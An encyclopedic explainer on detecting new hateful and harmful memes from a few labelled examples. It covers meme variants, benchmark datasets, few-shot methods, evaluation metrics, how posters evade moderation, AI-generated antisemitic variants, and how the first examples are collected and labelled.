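# Detecting new harmful memes from a few labelled examples

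## Harmful memes and learning from a few examples

An internet meme is an image, usually with text on it, that people copy and alter as they pass it on. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people for their race or religion, spread dangerous falsehoods or urge violence. Social media companies run software to detect these harmful memes among the billions of posts they carry. Such a detector usually learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled by hand. Memes change faster than people can label them, because people remix old memes, make new ones about news events, and sometimes alter a meme on purpose to get it past the detector. Researchers therefore try to adapt a detector to a new kind of meme with only a handful of labelled examples, which is called few-shot learning. Zero-shot learning uses no examples, only a question or a written rule.

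### Memes, templates and variants

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, much as a gene spreads by copying. Online usage is narrower. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) treats a meme as a family of images, videos or phrases that share a theme and that many people spread. Research on detection mostly uses the word for a single member of the family, the post that a moderator has to judge.

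Many memes start from a template, a reusable image or layout. Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *A Template Is All You Meme*, give the example of "Is This a Pigeon?", in which a man misidentifies a butterfly. Posters label the man and the butterfly to make a joke about whoever the man now stands for. The template carries part of the meaning, so a viewer who doesn't know it misses part of the message. *Social Meme-ing* (2023) makes the same distinction between the base image and the "fills" that people add to it. A variant of a template can also become a template with its own meaning, as the sad version of the cartoon character Pepe the Frog did when it became popular.

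Not every meme has a template, however. Hazman, McKeever and Griffith (2025), in *Beyond Meme Templates*, cite a random sample from meme research datasets in which only 55% did. The rest may share a smaller element with other memes, such as a character cut out and pasted into a new scene, a particular hat, or one panel of a comic strip. Software that compares whole backgrounds will miss these similarities.

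A variant is a meme made by changing the image, text, symbol or target of an earlier one. In *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) searched 13 months of images from the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan and found about 3,300 variants of one antisemitic caricature, some of them tied to particular countries, people or organisations. Zannettou and colleagues observe that a variant that catches on often branches into a sub-meme and picks up imagery from other memes. There is no clear point at which a variant becomes a new meme.

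### Hateful and harmful

A hateful meme attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex. The version of this definition that matters most for detection comes from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* by Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), who wrote it for a dataset that Facebook released. Attacks include any violent or dehumanising speech (such as comparing people to animals), statements that a group is inferior, calls to exclude or segregate it, and mockery of hate crimes. The definition deliberately excludes insults to celebrities, unless they target a protected characteristic. It also excludes attacks on terrorist organisations, but equating such an organisation with a whole ethnic group is still hateful. Applying the definition therefore requires some knowledge of the world as well as the ability to recognise insults.

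Harmful memes are the wider class, which also includes incitement, harassment and dangerous falsehoods. In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) define a meme as harmful if it has the potential to harm a person, an organisation, a community or society at large, and they count defamation as a harm. One of their examples likens American news channels to China, suggesting that the channels favour censorship. The meme attacks nobody for a protected characteristic and they do not regard it as offensive, but they class it as harmful to the broadcasters. This definition is so broad that a platform that removed everything meeting it would remove a good deal of ordinary political satire, so a good score on such data is weaker evidence of usefulness than it looks.

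Offensive memes fall between the two. *GOAT-Bench* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes them as material that may hurt or provoke anyone, whether or not it singles out a particular group. Some earlier research on text labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Kiela and colleagues rejected a separate offensive label because they considered the border between hateful and offensive unclear and thought the extra label made it harder to decide what to do with a post. *Beyond Hate* (2026) revisits that choice by separating uncivil speech from intolerant speech. Most of the datasets still use a simple yes-or-no label.

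### Harmless image, harmless caption

Memes are difficult for software because the attack may come only from the combination of image and text. For example, a photograph of a snail and the caption "The accounts team is on its way" are each harmless alone, but together they mock the accountants for being slow. If the caption named a nationality instead of the accounts team, the meme would compare a people to an animal, which is hateful under the definition above.

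The joke stops being insulting if either the image or the caption changes. The insult disappears if the snail is replaced with a photograph of people walking down a corridor, or if the snail stays and the caption becomes "Out for a stroll after the rain". Kiela and colleagues used such changes in their dataset, Hateful Memes. For as many hateful memes as they could, they added benign confounders, which are near-identical memes where a minimal change to the image or the text flips the label to not hateful. Their own illustration pairs "love the way you smell today" with a skunk, then with roses. A model that uses only the text must give both memes the same label, so it gets one wrong. A model that uses only the image fails in the same way when only the caption changes.

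To build the dataset, the team started with more than a million images from public American social media groups, then filtered and deduplicated them to get 162,000 memes. They removed non-English memes, memes that broke other rules (nudity, calls to violence) and memes with slurs, because a slur reveals the label without the image. This left about 46,000. For each one, annotators looked for a Getty Images stock photograph that would preserve the meaning, laid the original text over it, and passed the result to different annotators for a rating. If a meme was rated hateful, annotators tried to make confounders for it.

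The finished dataset holds 10,000 memes. In the development and test sets, 40% are hateful only when the image and text are combined, 10% are hateful in the image or text alone, 20% are benign image confounders, 20% are benign text confounders and 10% are random harmless memes. Half of the memes in these sets are therefore hateful. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports a lower share in the training set, where 36% of the 8,500 memes are hateful.

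The confounders made the memes hard to classify from text or image alone. In Kiela and colleagues' own tests, a text-only model classified 62.8% of the test memes correctly, and the weakest image-only model 52.4%, barely better than a coin toss. The best model they tried that combined text and image reached 69.5%. Trained annotators who were not experts reached 84.7%, so even people who knew the rule disagreed with the official label on roughly one meme in seven.

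Researchers still use the Hateful Memes dataset. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, uses 500 of its memes to test vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. But the dataset is less useful for studying variants, because the stock photographs that solved its licensing problem must have replaced most of the familiar templates. A high score shows that a model can interpret a picture and a caption together, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would recognise the next remix of a known meme.

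Three other datasets come up again and again in this field:

- MAMI, from Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, has 10,000 training and 1,000 test memes from social media and meme websites, half of them misogynous.
- HarM, also called HarMeme, is the set of 3,544 Covid-19 memes that Pramanick and colleagues labelled. Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *MOMENTA*, added memes on US politics, and later papers call the two parts Harm-C and Harm-P.
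- GOAT-Bench has 6,626 memes and asks five separate questions, on hatefulness, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and harmfulness. Lin and colleagues drew its memes from existing datasets, including the three above, so a good result on GOAT-Bench is not independent confirmation of a good result on those.

### From thousands of labels to a handful

To train a conventional classifier, engineers collect posts and pay people to label each one as harmful or harmless. The model gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and at first the scores are useless. A training algorithm compares each score with the human label and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. The engineers then choose a threshold, and the system flags every post that scores above it. The model learns whatever features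 happened to separate the harmful posts from the harmless ones in that collection, so it learns little about a symbol that appeared in none of them.

Collecting labelled memes is slow. Kiela and colleagues report an average of 27 annotator-minutes for each finished meme. At that rate, 10,000 memes would take 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. That figure includes finding stock photographs, so it overstates the time needed for labelling alone, though perhaps not by much: for HarM, three annotators each spent about 8.5 minutes on every meme, or about 25 minutes in total, without rebuilding any memes. A large company can hire more people, but it also needs more labels. Meta said in *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) that it usually takes several months to collect and label thousands or even millions of examples for each new type of content, and gave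 this as the reason for building its Few-Shot Learner. In *Modularized Networks for Few-shot Hateful Meme Detection* (2024), Cao, Lee and Jiang consider labelling on this scale often impractical for memes about a breaking event.

Few-shot methods start from a model that has already learned a lot about images and language, and use the new labels only to teach it what is new. Each labelled example is a "shot". Shot counts are easy to misread because some papers count shots in total and others count them per class. In Cao and colleagues' work, "4-shot" means four hateful and four harmless memes, eight in total.

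A detector can store the labelled examples and compare new posts with them. A model converts each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar posts close together, and retrieval finds the stored examples nearest to the new post. If those examples are hateful, the new post probably is too. Such a detector can be updated without retraining by adding an entry to its database, which is why Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) built one in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*. But a hateful meme and its benign confounder look almost the same. The researchers found that existing embeddings missed these small differences, and the comparison worked well only after they trained a new embedding space.

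Another way is to put the examples into the model's input, which is called in-context learning. An engineer gives a vision-language model a few labelled memes, called demonstrations, followed by the new post and a question about it. The model's weights don't change, so a moderator could update the detector as quickly as they could edit a page of text. The drawback is that the model has to process the demonstrations again with every post it judges.

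The remaining option is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A model with billions of weights can memorise eight examples, so engineers usually freeze it and train a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Cao and colleagues consider even an adapter too large to learn from eight memes. They trained three adapters beforehand on related tasks with plentiful data, then used the few labelled memes only to learn three numbers, which set how much of each adapter to mix in. Tuning takes more computation at the start than the other methods, but checking each post afterwards takes little.

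The methods are easy to combine. For instance, a system can retrieve the stored examples nearest to a new meme and use them as demonstrations. It is less clear which methods platforms rely on today. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes trials of more advanced AI systems meant to respond faster to real-world events, with people still writing the policies and checking the models, but it does not specify the techniques used.

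### How to read the scores

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the detector flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 60 of 90, or 67%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the detector gets right, here 93%, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%.

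Macro-F1, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, guards against this. The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either precision or recall is low. It is 63% for the harmful class and 96% for the harmless class, where precision is 870 of 910 and recall is 870 of 900, so macro-F1 is about 80%. The detector that flags nothing has an F1 of zero on the harmful class and a macro-F1 of only 47%. On a test set split evenly between two classes, a model that gives the same answer to everything gets 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 33.3%. Lin and colleagues recorded these scores for CogVLM, an open vision-language model, on the sarcasm task.

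Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are harmful. If the same detector screens a million posts of which only 1,000 are harmful, it still catches 60% of the harmful posts (600) and still flags one in thirty of the harmless ones (33,300). Its precision drops from 67% to under 2%. Precision measured on a test set that is half hateful is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live platform.

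AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC is the main measure for the Hateful Memes dataset. The best model that Kiela and colleagues tested when they released the dataset reached 75.4%, and Mei and colleagues reached 87.0% in 2023.

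A detector can rank posts perfectly and still miss every harmful one if its threshold is badly set. Suppose all 100 harmful posts in the table scored between 0.35 and 0.45 and all 900 harmless ones scored below 0.30. All 90,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless post would be in the right order, so AUROC would be 100%. But with the threshold at 0.5, the detector would flag nothing and its recall would be zero, whereas at 0.33 it would make no mistakes.

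Cao and colleagues saw something close to this when they tested one of their adapters, trained only on written hate speech, on memes without using any labelled memes. On HarM's test set of 124 harmful and 230 harmless memes, it had an AUROC of 74.3%, better than their full system's 73.4%. Its accuracy was 65.5%, only two memes better than the 65.0% from flagging nothing. They state that the adapter called every meme non-hateful, which cannot be quite right given the accuracies they report, but it clearly flagged very few. They blame the adapter's training, which taught it nothing about how image and text interact. They may be right, but its ranking was the best they obtained on this dataset, so much of the trouble must lie in the threshold for flagging a meme. The full system ranked the memes slightly worse and still classified 69.4% of them correctly.

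The threshold for calling a meme harmful can also be too low. With four demonstrations per class, OpenFlamingo-3B, a small open vision-language model, scored 35.0% accuracy on HarM for each of five different sets of examples, exactly what it would score by flagging every meme as harmful.

With thousands of labels, engineers routinely set some aside and pick the threshold that works best on them. In few-shot detection, there are hardly any labels to set aside. If only four harmful memes are labelled, a single one crossing the threshold changes the measured recall by 25 percentage points.

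## Working out how and why a meme has changed

When moderators can label only a handful of examples, the kind of change determines what a detector needs to learn from them. A lightly edited copy of a known hateful meme may need no new label, because the old one still applies. A symbol that has only recently gained a meaning needs someone to explain it. The cause matters too, because memes about an election will mostly fade once it is over, while posters who are trying to avoid removal will probably change their memes again in response to the next rule.

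### Six kinds of change

It helps to sort changes by what a detector has to do about them.

| Change | What stays the same | What the detector has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | Most of the image, and the message | Recognise the image despite the edit |
| New caption on an old template | The image | Read the caption and combine it with the image |
| Old message on a new image | The message | Recognise the message without a familiar picture |
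| New coded symbol | The group under attack | Learn what the symbol stands for |
| New target or event | The template, or the form of the attack | Know who or what the meme refers to |
| Innocent image that has acquired a hateful meaning | Possibly every pixel | Learn the new meaning and tell hateful uses from innocent ones |

Zannettou and colleagues show a group of near-identical images of Smug Frog, a self-satisfied version of Pepe, wearing a Nazi officer's cap in front of the gates of Auschwitz. Two are altered copies that add the emblem of the SS, which ran the concentration camps. This edit doesn't change the label. Software can group such images by their perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when someone alters a picture slightly.

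The same software helps much less with a new caption. One group of images in the study, built on the template Conspiracy Keanu, matched 126 entries in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of memes. Most were for other memes that add text to the same picture. A match on the image therefore identifies the template but not the message.

A detector has the opposite problem when an old message moves to a new image. The Happy Merchant, the meme whose variants Qu and colleagues traced on 4chan, is a caricature of a greedy, manipulative Jew. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) found numerous cases in which posters had inserted it into popular memes. The study counted only images that were unambiguously the Happy Merchant, because the mixed memes were harder to assess, and described its totals as a lower bound. A detector is also most likely to miss the mixed memes.

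The meaning of a coded symbol may be impossible to work out from the post alone. *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, a non-profit that campaigns against antisemitism online, reports that people posting online use a juice-box emoji to dehumanise Jews. Nothing about a juice box suggests this, and most people who use the emoji mean a drink. A labelled example can teach the detector that the symbol is sometimes hateful, but the detector also needs innocent examples to learn when it isn't.

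Zannettou and colleagues give an example of a meme changing in response to an event, the Pepe memes about Brexit that appeared after the British referendum of 2016. Memes can also take on new targets, as with the Happy Merchant variants that Qu and colleagues linked to particular countries, people and organisations. In *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) call changes in a meme's form or target "type shifting" and changes that follow events "temporal evolving". To study temporal evolving, they collected Twitter memes from each quarter of 2025.

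They mainly argue that the idea behind an attack often stays the same when the picture and target change. One of their examples directs a general complaint about parenting at "crazy" women. Another attributes the habit of wearing a nose stud to Black people. Both memes present something that many people do as typical of one group. If the argument is right, a detector that has learned this pattern from old memes needs fewer examples of each new target. The pattern helps less with a coded symbol, because somebody still has to supply the symbol's meaning.

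Pepe the Frog is the standard example of an innocent image that acquired a hateful meaning, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, lists him as a hate symbol. *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example in which Pepe appears with the words "Welcome to our neighborhood". The meme looks friendly unless the viewer knows that the far right adopted Pepe, in which case it looks threatening. But Zannettou and colleagues found Pepe and his variants among the most popular memes on every site they studied, including Twitter and Reddit, where people mostly shared harmless memes. A detector that flagged every Pepe would therefore flag many harmless posts.

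A meme can change in several of these ways at once. In another Smug Frog variant, two frogs drawn as the velociraptors from *Jurassic Park* hunt for the Happy Merchant. This variant is an altered copy of a frog meme and also puts an old antisemitic message on a new image.

### Tracing where a variant came from

To find out how a meme changed, researchers first have to decide what it changed from. Zannettou and colleagues collected 160 million images posted between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, Gab (a social network with very lax moderation) and the 4chan board /pol/. They then grouped similar images from three fringe communities: /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, a Reddit forum. In each community, 63% to 69% of the images fitted no group. Of the 63,900 groups, 12,600 matched an entry in Know Your Meme. Three of the researchers checked 200 of these matches and judged 89% correct.

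To build a family tree, they measured the distance between two groups as

distance = 1 − (0.4 × visual similarity + 0.4 × shared meme names + 0.1 × shared people + 0.1 × shared culture),

where each term in the brackets runs from 0 to 1. The last three terms compare the groups' Know Your Meme entries. Suppose two groups of frog images have a visual similarity of 0.9, the same meme name and the same culture, but no people in common. Their distance is 1 − (0.36 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.14, which makes them close relatives. If they had nothing in common except the name, it would be 0.6. In their map of the memes, the researchers drew a link wherever the distance was below 0.45.

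With this measure they sorted 525 groups of frog images from 23 memes into four large families. The families look sensible, but the researchers had to choose the weights by judgement because they had no known family relationships to test them against. The distance between two groups is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. Detectors can still use family relationships. *Evolver* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) paired memes that appeared to be related and had vision-language models reason step by step about how they evolved, which improved detection on Hateful Memes, MAMI and HarM.

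Qu and colleagues instead used embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in one shared space, and found that these embeddings combine in a regular way. Roughly speaking, if you add the embedding of a country's name to that of the Happy Merchant, the images nearest to the result tend to be versions of the caricature that represent that country. This also works with a second image in place of the name, so the method can find variants that fuse two pictures, which a comparison of whole images tends to miss. But an image that looks like a combination of two others was not necessarily made from either of them.

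### How variants leave fringe communities

Zannettou and colleagues also estimated how memes spread between communities. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model of events that trigger further events. Each community has a background rate at which it posts a given meme unprompted, and each posting temporarily raises the rate in every community. The model attributes each new posting to the background rate and to earlier postings, in proportion to how much each contributes to the rate at that moment.

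For example, suppose Reddit's background rate for a meme is two posts a day, and recent activity on /pol/ has temporarily raised the total rate to three. The next Reddit post counts as two-thirds Reddit's own and one-third /pol/'s. If that post triggers another on Twitter, /pol/ gets a third of the credit for that one too.

/pol/ users posted more of the matched images than any other community, about 1.57 million. By the model's estimate, every 100 postings on /pol/ led to only about 4 elsewhere, compared with 46 for The_Donald and 12 for the rest of Reddit. But /pol/ users posted so much that the board still accounted for 8.7% of the political meme postings on Reddit and 6.3% of those on Twitter. The researchers compare the board to natural selection, since its users produce a huge number of variants and only the most successful spread to other communities. This suggests that a platform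 that can label only a few memes would do better to wait until a variant begins to appear elsewhere, or to watch the communities whose memes spread, than to label everything that appears on a fringe board.

The study doesn't show that most harmful memes begin on the fringe. It followed only memes that had appeared in one of the three fringe communities, so it missed any that started on Twitter and stayed there. Know Your Meme, which also covers harmless memes, traces only 12% of its entries to 4chan and 21% to YouTube, and 28% have no known origin. The Twitter data were a 1% sample, so the model lacked most of the tweets that might have passed a meme on. The figures describe 2016 and 2017, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold today.

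### Remixing, news and evasion

Remixing alone can produce very many variants of a meme, without a news event or a ban to prompt them. Moderation on /pol/ is very lax, so its users had little reason to disguise antisemitic caricatures. Zannettou and colleagues still found one, the Happy Merchant, in 124 separate groups of images from the board. Some posters may have designed their versions to survive on stricter sites, but a large number of variants is not in itself evidence of evasion.

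Ordinary memes vary in the same way. *Social Meme-ing*, which used memes collected from Reddit in 2021, found sets of templates that look different but have similar meanings, and concluded that the choice between them is socially meaningful, much like a choice of words. A community may therefore replace one template with another for the same reasons it replaces old slang.

News events can bring new variants of a meme, such as the Brexit Pepes, or just more copies of old ones. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* describes a sudden and substantial rise in Gab posts with the Happy Merchant immediately after the far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017. This is a count of posts, and the study doesn't report how many of the images were new. If most were old, a detector that could already recognise the caricature could have handled the surge without new labels. Zannettou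 and colleagues also found that racist memes appeared at a steady rate on /pol/ but in bursts on Gab, which they thought might be reactions to world events.

The best evidence of deliberate evasion comes from hashtags rather than images. Some Instagram users form communities that promote eating disorders. After a press exposé, Instagram stopped returning results for searches on several of their hashtags and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had adopted altered spellings of the restricted tags. The new spellings helped people find posts when they could no longer search for the original tags, so moderation had prompted the change.

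*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later stopped using hashtags or other textual clues to mark their posts. Any study that finds posts by their hashtags will miss these users and so underestimate how much people changed their behaviour.

People may also use the unusual spellings to show that they belong to the community. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined over two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that unusual spellings became more common over time. They point out that distinctive language also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. A newcomer might copy an odd spelling to fit in, without knowing that Instagram had restricted the normal one. Both explanations could easily be true, with the restriction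 starting the practice and the community's sense of identity keeping it going.

### What would tell the causes apart

A change that follows a ban may have started before it, so researchers need to compare it with something, most usefully with similar material that the ban did not cover.

Suppose a platform restricts one hashtag but not a related one. Over the next six months, altered spellings rise from 2% to 20% of posts on the restricted topic, and from 2% to 8% on the unrestricted topic. The restriction probably didn't cause the 6-point rise on the unrestricted topic, unless users feared that their own hashtag would be restricted next. If altered spellings would have risen by the same 6 points on the restricted topic anyway, the restriction explains about 12 of the 18 points there.

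The same approach could work for images. A researcher would compare a banned template with a similar one that the platform still allows, or follow one template on two sites with different rules. Several other observations would also help:

- *Timing.* Evasion should begin soon after a platform changes its rules or starts to enforce them. A response to the news should follow the event, whatever the rules are, and should usually appear on several sites at once.
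- *Who changes.* If the accounts that lost posts are the ones that switch to a new version, evasion is likely. If mostly new accounts use it, they may simply have picked up the current fashion.
- *What changes.* Posters who want to evade a detector have a reason to alter whatever they think it checks while keeping the message clear to their audience. People who remix for fun also change things that make no difference to a detector, and often change the joke.
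- *What posters say.* Some discuss their reasons openly. This is direct evidence, although people also boast about fooling moderators when they have done nothing of the kind.

None of these is decisive alone. A war, for example, can give people new material for memes in the same week that it leads a platform to tighten its rules, and then the timing of a meme's change won't show which of the two caused it.

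Moderation can also change which posts are visible online, which can look like a change in the meme even if posters have changed nothing. About a third of the 307 posts in CyberWell's sample glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews, and platforms removed 87% of these. CyberWell's totals imply that platforms removed about 52% of the rest. Violent posts therefore made up 33% of the original sample but about 12% of what was left online.

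CyberWell found that the surviving posts were typically implicit, relying on humour, coded language or disclaimers such as a satire tag. The platforms had removed the blunter posts, so someone who looked only at the surviving ones might wrongly conclude that antisemites had become more subtle. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to collect posts before moderators reach them and keep a record of the ones that disappear.

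### Variants made with generative AI

People can now create a new variant of a meme by typing a sentence into an image or video generator. CyberWell's report contains some clear examples, but its numbers need careful interpretation. The group exists to press platforms to enforce their rules on antisemitism, and it flags posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube as a trusted partner. It searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X using antisemitic keywords and AI detection tools. Its analysts reviewed the results and confirmed 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026, most of them in English.

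The sample was not random, so it can't show how common such posts are or how fast they are increasing. CyberWell describes a sharp turning point in mid-2025, because 98.4% of the posts date from June 2025 or later. That may be right, since better video tools were appearing and Israel fought a 12-day war with Iran that June, but CyberWell may also have begun paying more attention to such posts. The analysts identified AI-made posts partly by platform labels, watermarks and captions, so they may have missed many without these signs.

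One example is a catchphrase about a land promise made 3,000 years ago, which mocks the Jewish historical connection to Israel and portrays Jews as greedy. It first circulated in comments. From July 2025, users turned it into videos with Veo 3, Google's video generator, and the videos then reappeared in comment sections to mock victims of antisemitic attacks. Of the six kinds of change, this is an old message on a new image. Making such a video now takes little skill, whereas a convincing one used to require actors or an animator.

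AI also lets a few people supply content to a large audience. One creator's AI-generated song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv spread to all the major platforms during the June war and makes up a significant share of CyberWell's sample. One Instagram account that specialised in fake news broadcasts published 5.5% of the posts in the sample and received 18.6% of the views.

There may be larger operations. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Rabbis Spread Antisemitism on TikTok* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a coordinated network of at least 49 accounts whose AI-generated rabbis repeated antisemitic stereotypes to more than 950,000 followers. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so those figures are better treated as a lead than as an established finding.

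These cases make it very plausible that variants have become easier to make, but none of them measures the effort involved. Better evidence would be a comparison of the number of distinct variants each poster makes, or the time between a news event and the first variants about it, before and after the tools became widely available.

How a detector can recognise a meme depends on whether people repost the same version or generate a new one each time. Software can match copies of a song or video to the original, however many accounts upload them. But two people who type the same insult into a generator get two different videos, which may share nothing but the message. A detector that has stored the first video may find no match for the second, so it has to recognise the insult itself.

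## Collecting and labelling the first examples

### From one report to a pool of candidates

A team may first hear of a new variant from a user who reports a post. The user may not explain the objection, and users also report posts that they merely dislike. Specialist groups can often supply the explanation. CyberWell, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), explains that the juice-box emoji works as a code because "juice" sounds close to "Jews". A team that knows this can search for the emoji.

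The team then searches for related posts, starting from the first find. They use software to find images with similar perceptual hashes or embeddings, and they manually search for the caption and check what else the same accounts have posted. Each confirmed find is a new starting point. But these searches mostly turn up posts that resemble the first one, so they can easily miss a version with a new picture and new words.

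A random sample would avoid that bias, but harmful posts are too rare for this to be practical. If one post in 5,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to look at about 100,000 posts to find 20. At ten seconds a post, that takes nearly 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, and most of the 20 would probably be unrelated to the new variant.

A model can make the search much shorter by suggesting candidates for people to check. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) used an open model, Gemma 3 12B, to give rough labels to 71,000 Arabic memes, then used these labels to choose 5,000 for people to judge. Of those, 1,850 (37%) were hateful. Another model later labelled only 580 of the remaining 66,000 as hateful. If that count is about right, a random 5,000 memes would have contained roughly 170 hateful ones. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because models miss some hateful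 memes.

Memes that the first model fails to recognise may never reach a person, so it's worth checking some of the rejects. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used a model to pick out comments about immigration from 278,000 German TikTok comments, then had a second model check 500 of the rejects. None was hostile to immigrants, which is reassuring but still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or 1,500 missed hostile comments among the 252,000 rejects. The check also could not reveal anything that both models misunderstood, so people need to do it when memes use a new coded symbol.

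People who check candidate memes should decide on a label before they see the model's. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of posts written to provoke anger on Japanese X, warns that a model's suggestions can sway subjective judgements. Checkers should also see the text posted with the meme. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) shows a meme that looks normal alone but mocks people's health when read with its post.

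### Harmless near misses

Harmful examples alone give a detector very little information about where the boundary between harmful and harmless memes lies. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small language models eight examples of a simple text task. When all eight had the same label, the models got at most 12% of items from the other class right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. One model scored 42% when seven of the eight labels matched and zero when all eight did. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the effect was much weaker in one that had been and that received the examples in its usual chat format. Even so, using only harmful examples creates an obvious risk that the detector will flag everything.

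The most useful harmless examples are near misses, which share as much as possible with the harmful posts. The benign confounders in Hateful Memes are near misses that annotators made on purpose. A team working on a variant that is currently circulating can usually find real ones, such as news reports about the meme, posts that mock it, and ordinary uses of its template.

Suppose that posters start using a photograph of a snail on a doorstep to attack immigrants from Veldia, an invented country. A first set of eight might look like this:

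| | Post | Label | Why it is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doorstep snail: "Another Veldian has moved in. Fetch the salt" | Harmful | The meme that a user reported |
| 2 | Doorstep snail with a Veldian flag on its shell: "They get everywhere" | Harmful | Only the picture identifies the target |
| 3 | Drawing of snails queuing at the Veldian border: "Call pest control" | Harmful | Same message, new image |
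| 4 | Photograph of a Veldian family with a snail emoji over each face | Harmful | The code without the template or a caption |
| 5 | Doorstep snail: "My parcel, three weeks late" | Harmless | Ordinary use of the template |
| 6 | News page showing post 1 under "Police investigate snail memes" | Harmless | Reports on the meme |
| 7 | Post 1 with "Grown man, scared of his neighbours" written across it | Harmless | Mocks the people who share the meme |
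| 8 | Doorstep snail: "The Veldian government answers my letter" | Harmless | Criticises a government, not a people |

A detector that flagged every snail would get the four harmful posts right and the four harmless ones wrong. If it flagged only snails that appear with a reference to Veldia, it would still get posts 6, 7 and 8 wrong. Posts 6 and 7 are the hardest because each contains the whole of post 1, so the detector has to work out how the poster is using it. Eight examples can't cover every case, and this set has no post that pretends to report on the meme in order to spread it.

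### Writing the rule while labelling

The team needs a written rule to label these posts, but it will probably get the rule wrong until it has tried to label some. Suppose the first draft is "Remove memes that use a snail to insult Veldia". Two labellers disagree about post 8, because it insults Veldia, or at least its government. They realise that the draft doesn't distinguish a country from its people, and that it gives no clear answer for post 7. The second draft is "Remove posts that use a snail to degrade people for being Veldian. Keep posts that show such a meme only to report on it or criticise it". They then have to recheck the labels they gave under the first draft.

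Hakimi and colleagues went through a similar process. In a pilot, they asked people only whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and the answers agreed only slightly more often than chance. They then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Agreement improved, and the team could see that most of the remaining disagreement was over the second question. The same split helped GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, which had tended to treat any negative comment that touched on immigration as hostile when given the single question.

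A model that will apply the labelling rule should be given the same rule as the human annotators. Kmainasi and colleagues' prompt for the models lists political groups as protected, but their guidelines for annotators do not. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be correct under the rule in the prompt.

### When people disagree about the label

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, translated 300 English memes into four other languages and asked at least five people in each of five countries whether each meme was hate speech. On average, the majority answers in two countries matched for 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed on 78%, the United States and India on only 67%, and all five countries on 44%. One meme, captioned "just in time for new year in cologne", was judged hateful only in Germany, where hundreds of women had reported being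 sexually assaulted in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015.

Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers pooled the annotators from all five countries and grouped them at random, the groups still agreed on only 79% of the memes. The researchers had chosen culturally sensitive topics, so agreement on ordinary memes may be higher. But a platform that takes all its labels from one country still ends up with that country's view of the borderline cases.

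Percentages like these are hard to compare because people agree on many labels by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In AHA-Memes, 37% of the memes are hateful. Two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 0.37² + 0.63², or 53%, of them. The three trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.91, which corresponds to agreeing on about 96%. By the same calculation, the 74% agreement between countries is a kappa of only about 0.47. On closely related measures, Hakimi and colleagues' pilot scored 0.175 with one question, and their later rounds scored 0.43 to 0.49 with two. Some of that gain may have come from dropping two of the eight annotators after a qualification test.

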